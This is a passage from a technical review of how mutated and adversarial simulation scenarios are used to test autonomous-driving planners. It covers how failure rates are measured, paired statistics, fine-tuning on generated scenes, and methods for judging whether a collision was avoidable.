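These group counts are not comparable. AV-FUZZER's third type, the slow car drifting in, covers at least two faults. In one run, Apollo estimated the car's speed as 0 when it was really 4.56 m/s. In another, it predicted the car's path correctly, but the planner still produced an overtaking path that crossed it. These runs count as one failure when grouped by motion but two when grouped by cause.

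Even before failures are grouped, their number depends on the counting rule. Cao and colleagues ran DriveFuzz 1,000 times and recorded 169 failing runs with 259 failure labels, because a single run can both cross a lane marking and pass a red light. Of the labels, 150 were for red lights and 23 for collisions. When the researchers checked the runs by hand, they disagreed with the recorded labels in 13 cases and were unsure about another 19.

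A fair comparison between two search methods gives both the same simulation time and groups all their failures by the same rule. If the failure totals come from each method's own paper, the difference between them mostly reflects the papers' different grouping rules.

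## How much do mutations raise the failure rate?

To measure how much difference the mutations make, a tester runs the same planner on each seed and its mutant, then compares the results. A search can find hundreds of failures without showing this difference.

### Measuring the effect of a mutation

Let f(S) be the share of runs of scenario S in which the planner fails. Over n pairs of seeds S and mutants S′, the increase is

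D = (1/n) Σ [f(S′ᵢ) − f(Sᵢ)].

A seed and its mutant share a road and most of their traffic, so harder roads in one set can't explain the difference in failure rate, D. In an invented example, a planner fails on both scenarios in 3 of 100 pairs, only on the mutant in 15 and only on the seed in 1. It therefore fails on 4 seeds and 18 mutants, and D is 14 percentage points. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 14 ± 7 points.

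Pairs from the same recording are rarely independent, because they share a road and often the same vehicles. If each recording supplies m pairs, and the differences within a recording have correlation ρ, the interval widens by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With five pairs from each of 20 recordings and a correlation of 0.25, the factor is 1.4, and the interval becomes 14 ± 10. A cluster bootstrap accounts for the correlation without an estimate of ρ. It draws 20 recordings at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs from each, recalculates D, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

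Increases in the failure rate are better reported in percentage points than as ratios, because planners seldom fail on the seed scenarios. A rise from 1% to 6% is a sixfold increase, but the ratio is undefined if the seed failure rate is 0%.

A search's hit rate, the share of its runs that end in failure, is a different measure because it also depends on how well the search chooses its edits. In the merge example, few random accelerations caused a collision, but a search that has found the dangerous range can choose every value from it. Nearly every run then ends in a collision, even though the operator and the planner have not changed.

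### A paired test of two learned planners

Zeng and colleagues made the most careful paired measurement so far, editing the motion of one neighbour in five-second scenes from two collections. For nuScenes, a dataset of city driving, a model trained on recordings generated the seeds. For CommonRoad, which includes American highway recordings, the neighbours followed their recorded motion and Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, supplied the ego vehicle's path.

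Their tool looks for the smallest change in the neighbour's acceleration and turning rate that creates a specified danger. It measures the size of a change by averaging

‖Δp‖² + Δv²

over the time steps, where Δp is the neighbour's displacement from its seed position in metres and Δv is the change in its speed in m/s. In a braking mutant, the neighbour ahead keeps its seed motion for 0.8 seconds. It must then brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for a second, so that the ego vehicle would hit it if the ego vehicle stayed on its seed path. In a cut-in, the neighbour must enter the lane at an unsafe gap. The other two types are a neighbour that turns across the ego vehicle's path and a pedestrian who crosses it.

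The tool sets the neighbour's motion first, then computes a safe response for the ego vehicle that starts 0.6 seconds after the danger becomes visible. It does not check whether the planner under test fails, so it can't select edits for causing failures.

A mutant counts as valid only if it passes a set of checks that share no code with the tool. The danger must occur in the mutant and not in the seed, the neighbour must stay on the road and clear of other traffic, and the computed response must avoid a collision. Of 400 attempts to produce braking and cut-in mutants, 284 passed. Because the tool has access to the neighbour's future motion when it computes the response, the researchers also tried a simpler response, in which the ego vehicle only brakes in its lane after the same delay. This avoided a collision in all 284 cases and never required braking harder than 2.0 m/s².

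They then ran 100 valid mutants from each collection, along with their seeds, on Diffusion Planner and on Flow Planner, a learned planner from *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025). Each planner drove each scene four times. A run failed if the ego vehicle caused a collision or left the drivable area. The table also includes a reactive planner as a reference and gives 95% intervals from a cluster bootstrap.

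| Scenes | Planner | Failures on seeds | Failures on mutants | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% | 5 (2 to 10) |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% | 17% | 15 (9 to 21) |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% | 10 (3 to 18) |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% | 18% | 15 (5 to 25) |
| CommonRoad | Reactive planner | 1% | 8% | 7 (2 to 12) |

Some differences look slightly off because of rounding. All the intervals are above zero. Almost all the learned planners' added failures were collisions with the edited neighbour, and none of the failures on seeds involved that neighbour, which is good evidence that the edits caused the increase.

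The size of the increase depends on which scenes the researchers kept. They dropped any seed in which the ego vehicle's path collided with something or left the road, which removed 37% of the full CommonRoad set. Diffusion Planner's 3% failure rate therefore doesn't apply to recorded traffic in general, especially since the seeds contain its own successful plans. The researchers also excluded mutants in which the intended danger never arose, which probably made the increase larger. The choice of seed path seems to matter less. When another planner supplied the paths on CommonRoad, the two learned planners' failure rates rose by 7 and 18 points instead of 10 and 15.

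### Which manoeuvres cause the extra failures

The increase varied with the type of danger, although some of the groups are very small.

| Manoeuvre | Scenes | Planner | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour turns across the path | nuScenes (4 scenarios) | Diffusion Planner | 50 (0 to 100) |
| Pedestrian crosses | nuScenes (11 scenarios) | Diffusion Planner | 20 (−2 to 57) |
| Cut-in | nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 2 (0 to 7) |
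| Braking | nuScenes | Flow Planner | 11 (3 to 18) |
| Braking | CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 12 (4 to 22) |
| Braking | CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 17 (3 to 29) |
| Cut-in | CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 4 (−3 to 16) |
| Cut-in | CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 9 (1 to 18) |

Turning and crossing made up only 15 of the 100 nuScenes scenarios but accounted for about four of Diffusion Planner's roughly five added failures. The same planner would have shown a much smaller increase on a test set made up almost entirely of cut-ins. An overall increase therefore means little without the mix of manoeuvres.

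Cut-ins may have caused fewer failures partly because of how the researchers defined them. A braking mutant has to end in a collision if the ego vehicle doesn't respond, whereas a cut-in mutant only has to leave an unsafe gap and must not cause a collision if the ego vehicle stays on its seed path. A planner that ignored the neighbouring vehicle could therefore pass the cut-in tests if it stayed on that path.

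### What happens when the mutants get harder

Zeng and colleagues can make their mutants more difficult by changing one number, the severity constant a. In a braking mutant with this constant, the neighbour brakes to a standstill so that, when the ego vehicle is first allowed to respond, it must brake harder than a to stop behind the neighbour.

On nuScenes, raising the constant to 4 m/s² increased the median required deceleration of valid braking mutants from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s². The measured values are below 4 because they include only the braking needed to avoid contact within the five seconds, while the constant applies to a full stop. Raising the constant also reduced the number of mutants that passed the checks from 73 to 64 out of 100.

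The next table compares default and harder mutants made from the same scenes.

| Mutants | Planner | Failures at default | Failures at a = 4 m/s² | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, nuScenes (64) | Diffusion Planner | 8% | 11% | 3 (0 to 6) |
| Braking, nuScenes (64) | Flow Planner | 13% | 42% | 29 (18 to 38) |
| Braking, CommonRoad (82) | Diffusion Planner | 9% | 28% | 20 (11 to 29) |
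| Braking, CommonRoad (82) | Flow Planner | 14% | 57% | 43 (32 to 52) |
| Cut-in, nuScenes (62) | Diffusion Planner | 2% | 15% | 12 (6 to 20) |
| Cut-in, nuScenes (62) | Flow Planner | 9% | 58% | 49 (38 to 65) |

From the default to the harder braking mutants, Flow Planner's failure rate roughly tripled on nuScenes and quadrupled on CommonRoad, although both sets had passed the same checks for a safe response. Diffusion Planner's rate barely changed on nuScenes. The two planners' failure rates on that dataset differ by 5 percentage points on the default mutants and 31 on the harder ones, so a tester who used only the default mutants could miss most of the difference.

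The planners drove at only two levels of severity, too few to show whether failures rise steadily or jump at a threshold. In the harder cut-ins, the neighbouring vehicle also brakes to a standstill after entering the lane, so the rise in the failure rate from 9% to 58% reflects both the greater severity and the added braking.

Failures on the default mutants are less common but arguably more worrying. Half of the valid braking mutants on nuScenes required a deceleration of no more than 0.5 m/s², which a driver could often achieve by lifting off the accelerator.

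### Why a higher rate does not mean a better tool

Zeng and colleagues compared their tool with another method, which adds up hand-written scores for danger, safety and smooth driving. The planners failed more often on the other method's mutants. On nuScenes, Diffusion Planner failed on 11% of them and Flow Planner on 46%, compared with 6% and 17% of the default mutants from Zeng's tool. On the 89 scenes where both methods produced a usable mutant, the gap was 5 percentage points for Diffusion Planner and 38 for Flow Planner.

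The rival also made much larger edits. It moved the neighbour a median of 23.7 metres from its seed path, compared with 9.4 metres for the researchers' mutants, and its braking mutants on nuScenes had a median required deceleration of 1.5 m/s² rather than 0.5. This difference in difficulty probably explains much of the gap in failure rates. With the severity constant at 4 m/s², the researchers' own braking mutants raised Flow Planner's failure rate to 42%, close to the rival's overall figure.

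Comparing the tools at the same difficulty is fairer. With the constant at 2 m/s², the researchers' braking mutants on nuScenes also had a median required deceleration of 1.5 m/s². At that level, the two tools were about equally productive on this manoeuvre, with 72 of the researchers' 100 attempts valid, compared with 71 for the rival. The rival did worse elsewhere. Even after 480 extra runs to tune its weights, 48% of its attempts were valid at the default settings across braking and cut-ins in both collections, compared with 71% for the researchers' tool.

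### A larger rise when the edit targets the planner

In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) found a far larger increase. They tested UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end planners, which turn camera images directly into a path. Each planner drove more than 500 recorded Waymo segments twice. In the first run, the neighbours replayed their recorded motion and the system stored the ego vehicle's path. A prediction model then proposed 32 paths for one neighbour, and the system chose the one that scored best on likelihood, smoothness and how soon it would hit the ego vehicle's stored path. In the second run, the neighbour followed that path.

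UniAD completed 87% of the segments in the first run and 40% in the second. VAD completed 81% and then 41%. The share of unfinished segments therefore rose by 47 percentage points for UniAD and 40 for VAD, compared with the 5 to 15 points that Zeng and colleagues measured for learned planners at their default setting.

Differences in method could explain much of this gap. Geng and colleagues aimed each edit at the path that the same planner had just driven. They did not check whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the resulting collision, so some of the added failures may be collisions that no planner could have avoided. They also reported no confidence intervals.

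Image quality may also have contributed. A generator produced the camera images in both runs, so poor images alone can't explain the difference. However, in a separate check on nuScenes, UniAD's score for detecting objects fell from 38 on real images to 18 on generated ones. A planner that detects objects poorly may drive safely in calm traffic but fail when a neighbouring vehicle cuts in, and in a paired comparison that failure would count as an effect of the cut-in.

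### What happens when testers add road users

The evidence on insertion is weaker. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduced interPlan, a benchmark of 80 scenarios made by adding parked cars, crashed vehicles, traffic cones, jaywalkers and moving traffic to nuPlan recordings. The table compares planners' scores out of 100 on ordinary nuPlan scenes and on interPlan. The last three columns give scores for lane changes in low, medium and high traffic density, with cars at most 100, 50 and 33 metres apart.

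| Planner | Ordinary scenes | interPlan | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 42 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| IDM (rules) | 77 | 31 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| IDM+MOBIL (rules) | 75 | 31 | 71 | 21 | 70 |
| GameFormer (learned) | 75 | 11 | 0 | 20 | 21 |
| DTPP (learned) | 73 | 25 | 40 | 36 | 34 |

These large drops are in a score that combines safety, comfort and progress, so they don't show that the collision rate rose. The score falls to zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision or gets stuck behind an obstacle. In the lane-change scenes, PDM-Closed never collided, but it can't change lanes, so it never reached the lane it was supposed to enter. The added road users account for only part of the drop, because the ordinary scenes are not the seeds of the interPlan scenes, and Hallgarten and colleagues also changed some routes and made some neighbouring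 vehicles more assertive.

Traffic density is the closest measure of how many road users were added, but scores did not change consistently with it. PDM-Closed and IDM scored the same at every density because they stayed in their lane. IDM+MOBIL, which can change lanes, did badly only at medium density. Each density level had ten scenes, too few to support firm conclusions.

The researchers also showed why a tester should run the seeds. They looked at 51 ordinary nuPlan scenes on which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of these the simulation was at fault, for example because the ego vehicle started too close to an obstacle, and in another eight the simulated neighbours drove unsafely. A tester who added a car to one of these scenes and ran only the mutant could easily blame the new car for the low score.

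Later work has extended interPlan but has not measured the effect of insertion alone. The Flow Planner paper used a larger set of 335 scenes with reactive traffic. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) introduced a version limited to recoverable situations in which the ego vehicle has to yield, leaving out those dominated by cones and stopped objects. Planners have also improved. The best planner in the original paper scored 53 on interPlan, while the hybrid planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026) scored 74.

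The SemanticPlan dataset in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) would suit a paired test. It has more than 230 scenarios of over 50 types. Each scenario has one to eight hand-designed road users, and each type appears in three to five different nuPlan scenes. A tester could run every base scene with and without the added road users, and check whether each type has the same effect in different scenes.

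### Cars added to camera images

End-to-end planners need images of the added car. In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 14 nuScenes recordings with a neural renderer, which can produce views the cameras never took. They placed a vehicle on a collision course with the ego vehicle. The added vehicle was stationary in the ego vehicle's lane, approached head-on or crossed from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the added vehicle's position, heading and speed.

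The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision. The correction step adjusts the network's planned path to avoid objects the planner has detected. Under the braking rule, the vehicle drives at a constant speed and brakes for any detected object less than two seconds ahead.

| Planner | Stationary | Head-on | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD without correction | 88% | 98% | 80% | 89% |
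| UniAD with correction | 35% | 92% | 79% | 69% |
| VAD without correction | 96% | 100% | 82% | 93% |
| VAD with correction | 29% | 74% | 50% | 51% |
| Braking rule using UniAD's detections | 10% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The braking rule used the same detections as UniAD and avoided nine in ten collisions with stationary vehicles, so UniAD had usually detected the vehicle it hit. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that DiffusionDrive, a newer planner, had reliably detected the other vehicle in 96% of its collisions on NeuroNCAP.

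These rates do not measure the effect of adding a car, because Ljungbergh and colleagues did not run the unmodified scenes in closed loop. They also removed all other moving traffic and set the ego vehicle's starting state so that it would crash after about four seconds if it did nothing. A full evaluation now has 2,000 runs per planner, but these come from only 14 recordings, so confidence intervals that treated the runs as independent would be much too narrow.

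Results from different papers are also hard to compare. *CriticalScenes* reports that the unmodified SparseDrive planner collided in 52.7% of NeuroNCAP runs, but Seyam and colleagues measured 28.0%. The cause is unclear, and the gap is about as large as the biggest improvement from fine-tuning in either paper. Comparisons within one paper are safer, since they at least use the same set-up.

How a simulator renders the added car can also affect the result. *RECAST* (2026) tested one planner in 54 runs for each of several ways of rendering the other vehicle. The planner's collisions and progress varied with the rendering, so a failure after an insertion may come from a badly rendered car.

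*HUGSIM* (2024) is closer to a graded test of adding vehicles. Its easy scenes have no extra vehicles, and its medium scenes typically have one moving at constant speed, according to *PlanWAM* (2026). The hard and extreme levels add more vehicles, some of which try to hit the ego vehicle. But the public set has 80 easy and 157 medium scenarios, so a tester can't match them all one to one. The higher levels also change both the number of vehicles and their behaviour.

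None of these studies isolates one insertion operator while keeping everything else fixed. A tester could do so with three versions of each scene: the seed, the seed with a car added where the ego vehicle needn't react to it, and the seed with the same car in the ego vehicle's path. If the planner failed on the second version but not on the seed, the likely cause would be the rendering or the mere presence of another car. The difference in failure rate between the second and third versions would measure the effect of the conflict.

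### Training on mutants

Mutants can also help lower a planner's failure rate. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the published Diffusion Planner model. Generated scenes made up one ninth of the training samples, and the rest came from the model's original training data. In each generated scene, the planner learned to imitate the safe response computed by the tool. They repeated the training three times for each kind of scene and averaged the results.

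They tested the planners on 616 new mutants and on the 559 seeds used to create them. Progress is the distance the ego vehicle travelled as a percentage of the recorded driver's distance. The table gives the change in progress relative to a planner retrained only on its original data.

| Added training scenes | Failures on mutants | Failures on seeds | Change in progress on seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
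| None | 36.8% | 5.4% | – |
| Unedited seeds | 40.5% | 4.9% | +1.3 points |
| Mutants | 34.0% | 3.3% | −1.1 points |
| Mutants with a longer following distance | 26.7% | 1.8% | −3.7 points |
| The same, with severity constant 4 m/s² | 24.2% | 1.8% | −4.2 points |

The failure rates on mutants are high because the researchers chose test mutants on which the published or retrained planner had failed or come within 4.6 metres of the neighbour. This makes the planner in the first row look worse than it should. Comparing planners trained on mutants with planners trained on unedited seeds avoids most of that bias, and training on mutants gave a failure rate 6.5 points lower (4.5 to 9.4).

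Requiring a safe response reduced failures more than the dangerous situations alone did. For the fourth row, the researchers used nearly the same set of dangerous situations but required the ego vehicle to stay at least 1.5 seconds behind the neighbour soon after the danger appeared. This reduced failures on mutants by a further 7.3 points (5.3 to 10.1), but the planner also made less progress on the seeds, where nothing dangerous happened. The rival method showed the same trade-off. Including a 1.5-second following distance in its safety score lowered its failure rate to 21.7% but reduced progress by 4.5 points.

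The loss of progress didn't appear on 60 ordinary nuPlan recordings, where every fine-tuned planner stayed within about 1 point of the retrained one. The generated training scenes covered only braking and cut-ins on highways, so the experiment doesn't show whether the planner would also improve at junctions.

Fine-tuning gave mixed results for end-to-end planners. In *CriticalScenes*, fine-tuning on 100 generated scenes reduced SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP from 52.7% to 28.2%, but UniAD's only from 66.7% to 65.2%. The SparseDrive figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers kept the version from the training round with the best closed-loop results, apparently on the same benchmark. Fine-tuning also made SparseDrive's plans less accurate in ordinary driving. On standard nuScenes scenes, the average distance between its planned position three seconds ahead and the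 recorded driver's position rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres.

Seyam and colleagues used only 50 scenes per planner but designed them around each planner's weaknesses. They copied the part of the planner's network that chooses the path and used it to find which neighbour motions would be most dangerous. Training on these scenes cut the collision rate on NeuroNCAP from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. When they instead trained DiffusionDrive on the scenes made for SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 points rather than 18.3. Swapping scenes reduced the benefit less for SparseDrive, but a developer can't assume that mutants made for one planner will help another as much.

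## When is a collision in a mutated scene the tested vehicle's fault?

A mutation can raise the failure rate just as much by putting a car where no vehicle could avoid hitting it as by exposing slow braking. Geng and colleagues' results, for example, may mix both kinds of collision. An engineer who wants to improve the software has to separate them.

Three questions help determine fault in a collision: could any vehicle have avoided it, could a careful human driver have avoided it, and who broke the traffic rules? The answers often support the same verdict, which makes the questions easy to confuse, but they can support different verdicts about a single cut-in.

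### One cut-in, three answers

The ego vehicle is driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with traffic on both sides, so it can brake but not swerve. A vehicle in the next lane, travelling at 15 m/s, cuts in ahead and holds its speed. This example treats the lane change as instantaneous. The ego vehicle must slow by 10 m/s before the gap closes. An ideal vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as the other vehicle cuts in needs a gap of 10² / (2 × 8), or 6.3 metres.

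A careful driver needs more room. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes a model of such a driver. The model takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². If the build-up counts as 0.3 seconds of extra delay, the driver needs

10 × (0.4 + 0.75 + 0.3) + 10² / (2 × 7.6) = 21 metres.

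| Gap at the cut-in | Could any vehicle avoid a collision? | Could the careful driver? | Who broke the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | No | No | The neighbour |
| 15 m | Yes | No | The neighbour |
| 25 m | Yes | Yes | The neighbour |

The neighbour cut in too close every time, but an ego vehicle that crashes at 25 metres still has a weakness worth fixing. At 15 metres, the verdict depends on whether the software has to match a careful human or the best possible machine. If the speed limit were 80 km/h, the legal answer could change because the ego vehicle would have broken a rule too, but it would still need the same gap.

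### Excluding collisions by type

The easiest way to judge fault is to look only at how the collision happened. In *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2024) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to add vehicles, pedestrians and bad weather while Apollo 7.0 was driving. They excluded collisions in which a road user suddenly appeared inside the ego vehicle's safety zone, or a neighbouring vehicle or pedestrian ran into its side or rear.

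Their safe distance between a following vehicle at speed v_f and a leading one at v_l is

½ (v_f² / 6 − v_l² / 6) + 5 metres.

For an ego vehicle at 15 m/s behind a car at 10 m/s, the formula gives 15.4 metres. It allows no reaction time, on the grounds that automated vehicles respond almost instantly. In practice the software has to detect a road user and plan a response, and the ego vehicle travels another 1.5 metres for each tenth of a second this takes.

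The agent must also place each new road user at a distance that depends on its size and speed. With this constraint, tests produced an average of 18.9 collisions that counted and 2.2 that the researchers excluded, compared with 9.0 and 4.4 when distances were random. The constraint reduced the excluded share from about a third to a tenth, which avoided many runs that a filter would have discarded afterwards.

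The point of contact is poor evidence of who caused a collision. If the ego vehicle turns left across the path of an oncoming car, that car may hit it in the side, and excluding side hits would discard a serious planning error. Excluding rear hits could also discard the ego vehicle's errors, since a following car may run into it when it brakes hard for a shadow. Excluding rear hits makes more sense under log replay, where following cars can't brake in response to the ego vehicle.

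### Checking the stopping distance

A stopping-distance check tests whether the ego vehicle had room to brake. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) apply this check to collisions in CARLA simulator scenarios devised by two language models. The "Student", GPT-5 nano, writes ten scenarios at a time. Each scenario lasts one minute and, for every ten seconds, gives two neighbouring cars a target speed and one of eight positions around the ego vehicle. When the collision rate or the time to collision stops improving, the "Teacher", GPT-5 mini, reads the last ten results and writes the Student one line of advice, such as having one car cut in while the other blocks the ego vehicle's way out.

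The researchers ran the method ten times in each of two setups on a highway map, with CARLA's built-in driver controlling the ego vehicle. On average, 90.79% of the scenarios ended in a collision. The figure was 79.09% for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that uses the same grid of positions, and 64.03% for ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback from the simulator. However, PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour, 179 compared with the method's 136.

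The Teacher may not have helped much. In the first setup, 78% of the scenarios were written with its advice, and 90.8% of those led to a collision, compared with 92.6% of the scenarios the Student wrote alone. This comparison may understate the Teacher's effect, because it steps in only when the search is going badly.

A collision rate above 90% could simply mean that the neighbours were ramming the ego vehicle. Ghazal and colleagues therefore look back over the two seconds before each impact. They call a collision avoidable if, at any sampled instant, the ego vehicle had at least 5 metres of free space to one side, or if the clear distance ahead exceeded

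v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres.

Here 6.5 m/s² is the assumed maximum braking and 1.5 metres is a safety margin. At 15 m/s, the required distance is 17.3 + 1.5 = 18.8 metres. The table gives the share of collisions that met this definition.

| Ego vehicle's target speed | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 39.80% | 30.91% | 23.56% |
| 48 mph | 80.27% | 30.80% | 78.65% |

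The researchers' figure of 60.04% is the average of the two Teach-to-Crash results, which differ by a factor of two. The ego vehicle's speed may explain part of the difference. At the full target speeds, the required distance is 57 metres in the first setup and 37 in the second, so the same stretch of clear road passes the check more easily in the second. However, PAFOT's share barely changed, so speed can't be the whole explanation. The driving software also affects the result. With a learned driver based on TransFuser at 60 mph, the avoidable share for Teach-to-Crash rose to 84.06%.

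Teach-to-Crash also had an advantage over competing methods. The Student is instructed to produce avoidable collisions, and the results given to both models include the avoidability label. PAFOT instead searches for close approaches and early collisions.

The formula leaves out reaction time. At 15 m/s, a delay of 0.6 seconds adds 9 metres, which raises the required distance from 18.8 to 27.8 metres. If there was no free space to the side and the longest clear distance was 25 metres, the collision would change from avoidable to unavoidable.

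The formula also treats the car ahead as stationary. If that car holds a steady 10 m/s, the ego vehicle has to slow by only 5 m/s, and it needs 3.4 metres including the margin. The check can therefore label an easily avoidable collision as unavoidable. It also assumes the same braking on every road surface, although these tests used only sunny weather.

More seriously, the check doesn't consider whether the ego vehicle had any reason to brake. If the lane ahead was empty two seconds before a collision, the check classifies the collision as avoidable, even if the neighbour swerved across only half a second before impact. The check also accepts free space to the side that appears only a tenth of a second before impact, although moving 2 metres sideways takes a full second even at a hard 4 m/s².

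Ghazal and colleagues chose these thresholds themselves and describe the avoidable share as weak evidence that a scenario exposes a correctable fault. That seems right, particularly because the share depends heavily on the ego vehicle's speed.

### Checking what the ego vehicle could detect

Babikian, Ficsor and colleagues (2024), in *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions*, used what the sensors could detect to judge whether a collision was avoidable. They tested TransFuser at two junctions in CARLA, with one to three neighbours whose paths overlapped the ego vehicle's. The neighbours ignored traffic lights and followed fixed paths, timed to meet the ego vehicle.

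A collision counted as avoidable if the other car was within range of both the camera and the laser scanner for at least 90% of the last 60 frames, or 2.7 of the last 3 seconds. Of 3,730 runs, 141 contained an unavoidable collision, which the researchers give as 3.7%. Nearly 1,900 other runs ended in a collision, so the unavoidable cases made up about 7% of the runs with collisions.

Low speeds probably helped to keep this share small. The vehicles drove at 3 m/s inside the junction and 4 m/s outside it. At 4 m/s, a car that brakes at 6.5 m/s² stops in 1.2 metres. The same test on a highway could give a very different result. The test also doesn't establish that the ego vehicle could have avoided the collision, since a neighbour on a fixed path can drive into an ego vehicle that has already stopped in plain view.

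One of the junctions provides better evidence that the software was at fault. Its four arms have the same shape, so left turns from each direction involve matching sets of movements. Yet the ego vehicle collided in 39% of left turns from the safest direction and 95% from the most dangerous. Babikian and colleagues attribute the difference to scenery, such as houses and trees. If the neighbours' motion had made most of these collisions inevitable, the rates should have been similar from every direction.

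### Searching for a safe path

A stricter test looks for a path that would have kept the ego vehicle safe. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues (2021) made nine versions of each of 70 random driving sequences in NVIDIA's simulator, with one or two nearby cars steering towards the ego vehicle for three to five seconds. A rule-based driver controlled the ego vehicle, and 208 of the 630 versions ended in an accident.

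For each accident, their program searches for a way out:

1. Start half a second before the collision and find every position the ego vehicle could reach in the next half second, given its limits on steering and acceleration.
2. Remove positions that are off the road or overlap another car.
3. Repeat from the remaining positions until one second after the original collision.
4. If no path survives, start again half a second earlier.

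The "critical time" is how long before the collision the ego vehicle had to act, determined by the latest starting point that still leaves a safe path. To keep the search manageable, the program rounds positions to a half-metre grid and merges paths that reach the same position, speed and heading.

The ego vehicle could have avoided more than 90% of the accidents by taking the right action about two seconds before impact. In one case, two cars approached from behind, and the ego vehicle could have escaped by changing lanes immediately. A rule that excludes collisions where the ego vehicle is hit from behind would have discarded this accident.

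The 90% figure describes an ideal driver, because the program has every neighbour's future position and can start to dodge before an attacking car has done anything unusual. Zeng and colleagues' tool, by contrast, makes the ego vehicle wait until the danger is visible before it reacts.

The neighbours also keep to their original paths while the program varies the ego vehicle's path. The 90% could be too high, because a real attacker might follow the ego vehicle into the next lane, or too low, because an ordinary driver in that lane might brake to let it in. Ghodsi and colleagues tried a version that could include such reactions, but it was hard to scale and needed too much storage.

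They also count the safe paths and measure how much steering and acceleration each one requires. These measures distinguish avoidable collisions with thousands of safe paths from those that only one perfectly timed swerve would have prevented.

### Replaying the scene with a different planner

A path on a grid is hypothetical because no vehicle has driven it. The strictest test puts a different driver in the same scene and checks whether it avoids a collision.

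*Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) defines a collision as avoidable if another configuration of the same planner avoids it. An engineer can apply this definition without expert knowledge of driving. The paper compares two search methods on a path planner from an industrial partner. The sequential method first finds a collision and then looks for a configuration that avoids it, while the combined method looks for both at once. The combined method found more avoidable collisions, sometimes where the sequential method found none. The sequential method can fail because a search for collisions alone can settle on ones so severe that no configuration avoids them.

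Wang et al. (2023) later built a testbench on a similar idea, which pairs each collision with a collision-free remedy.

Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, rewind the simulation to two seconds before each collision. They first try up to 100 other settings of the planner's three adjustable parameters. If none prevents the collision, a separate agent takes over and chooses the action with the lowest estimated collision risk at each step. Neighbouring road users react to the new driving instead of repeating their earlier motion.

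The tested vehicle used a simple rule-based planner at a junction in Japan, where traffic drives on the left. The neighbouring vehicles' drivers came from sets of 50 trained drivers. Within each set, the drivers behaved either similarly or diversely. Each row of the table covers 15,000 simulations.

| Scene | Neighbours | Collisions | Avoided with new settings | Avoided only by the other agent | Not avoided |
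|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns right | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns right | Diverse | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side | Diverse | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

New settings avoided about half of the collisions in every row, and these are the easiest for an engineer to act on. Collisions that only the other agent avoided suggest that the planner needs a new ability, such as steering around an obstacle.

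The last column is less certain. A successful replay shows that the collision was avoidable in that simulation, but a failed one shows only that these attempts didn't work. The ego vehicle in this experiment had a top speed of 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so two seconds was just long enough for it to stop from full speed. Stopping would not always have helped, because in one group of unavoidable collisions a neighbour left its course and headed straight for the ego vehicle.

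Settings that avoid one collision aren't necessarily better overall. In one of Nishiyama and colleagues' cases, the car ahead stopped in the middle of a turn. The ego vehicle braked, lost track of that car because it was monitoring too narrow an area, and accelerated into it. Monitoring a wider area should have prevented the collision, but the researchers warn that it could also affect driving elsewhere. A tester should therefore also run any settings that avoid the collision on the seed scenarios, to check that the vehicle still makes reasonable progress.

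### The careful driver in UN rules

Regulators usually compare an automated vehicle with a good human driver, not an ideal machine. Under paragraph 5.1.1 of UN Regulation No. 157, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable" (quoted from Lexploria, a legal database). The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020).

Preventability concerns what a driver could do in the situations a manufacturer should foresee. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that the regulation provides two driver models for three kinds of motorway event: a cut-in, a car ahead that brakes, and a car ahead that changes lanes and reveals a slower one. The system must avoid an accident in any scenario the models classify as preventable.

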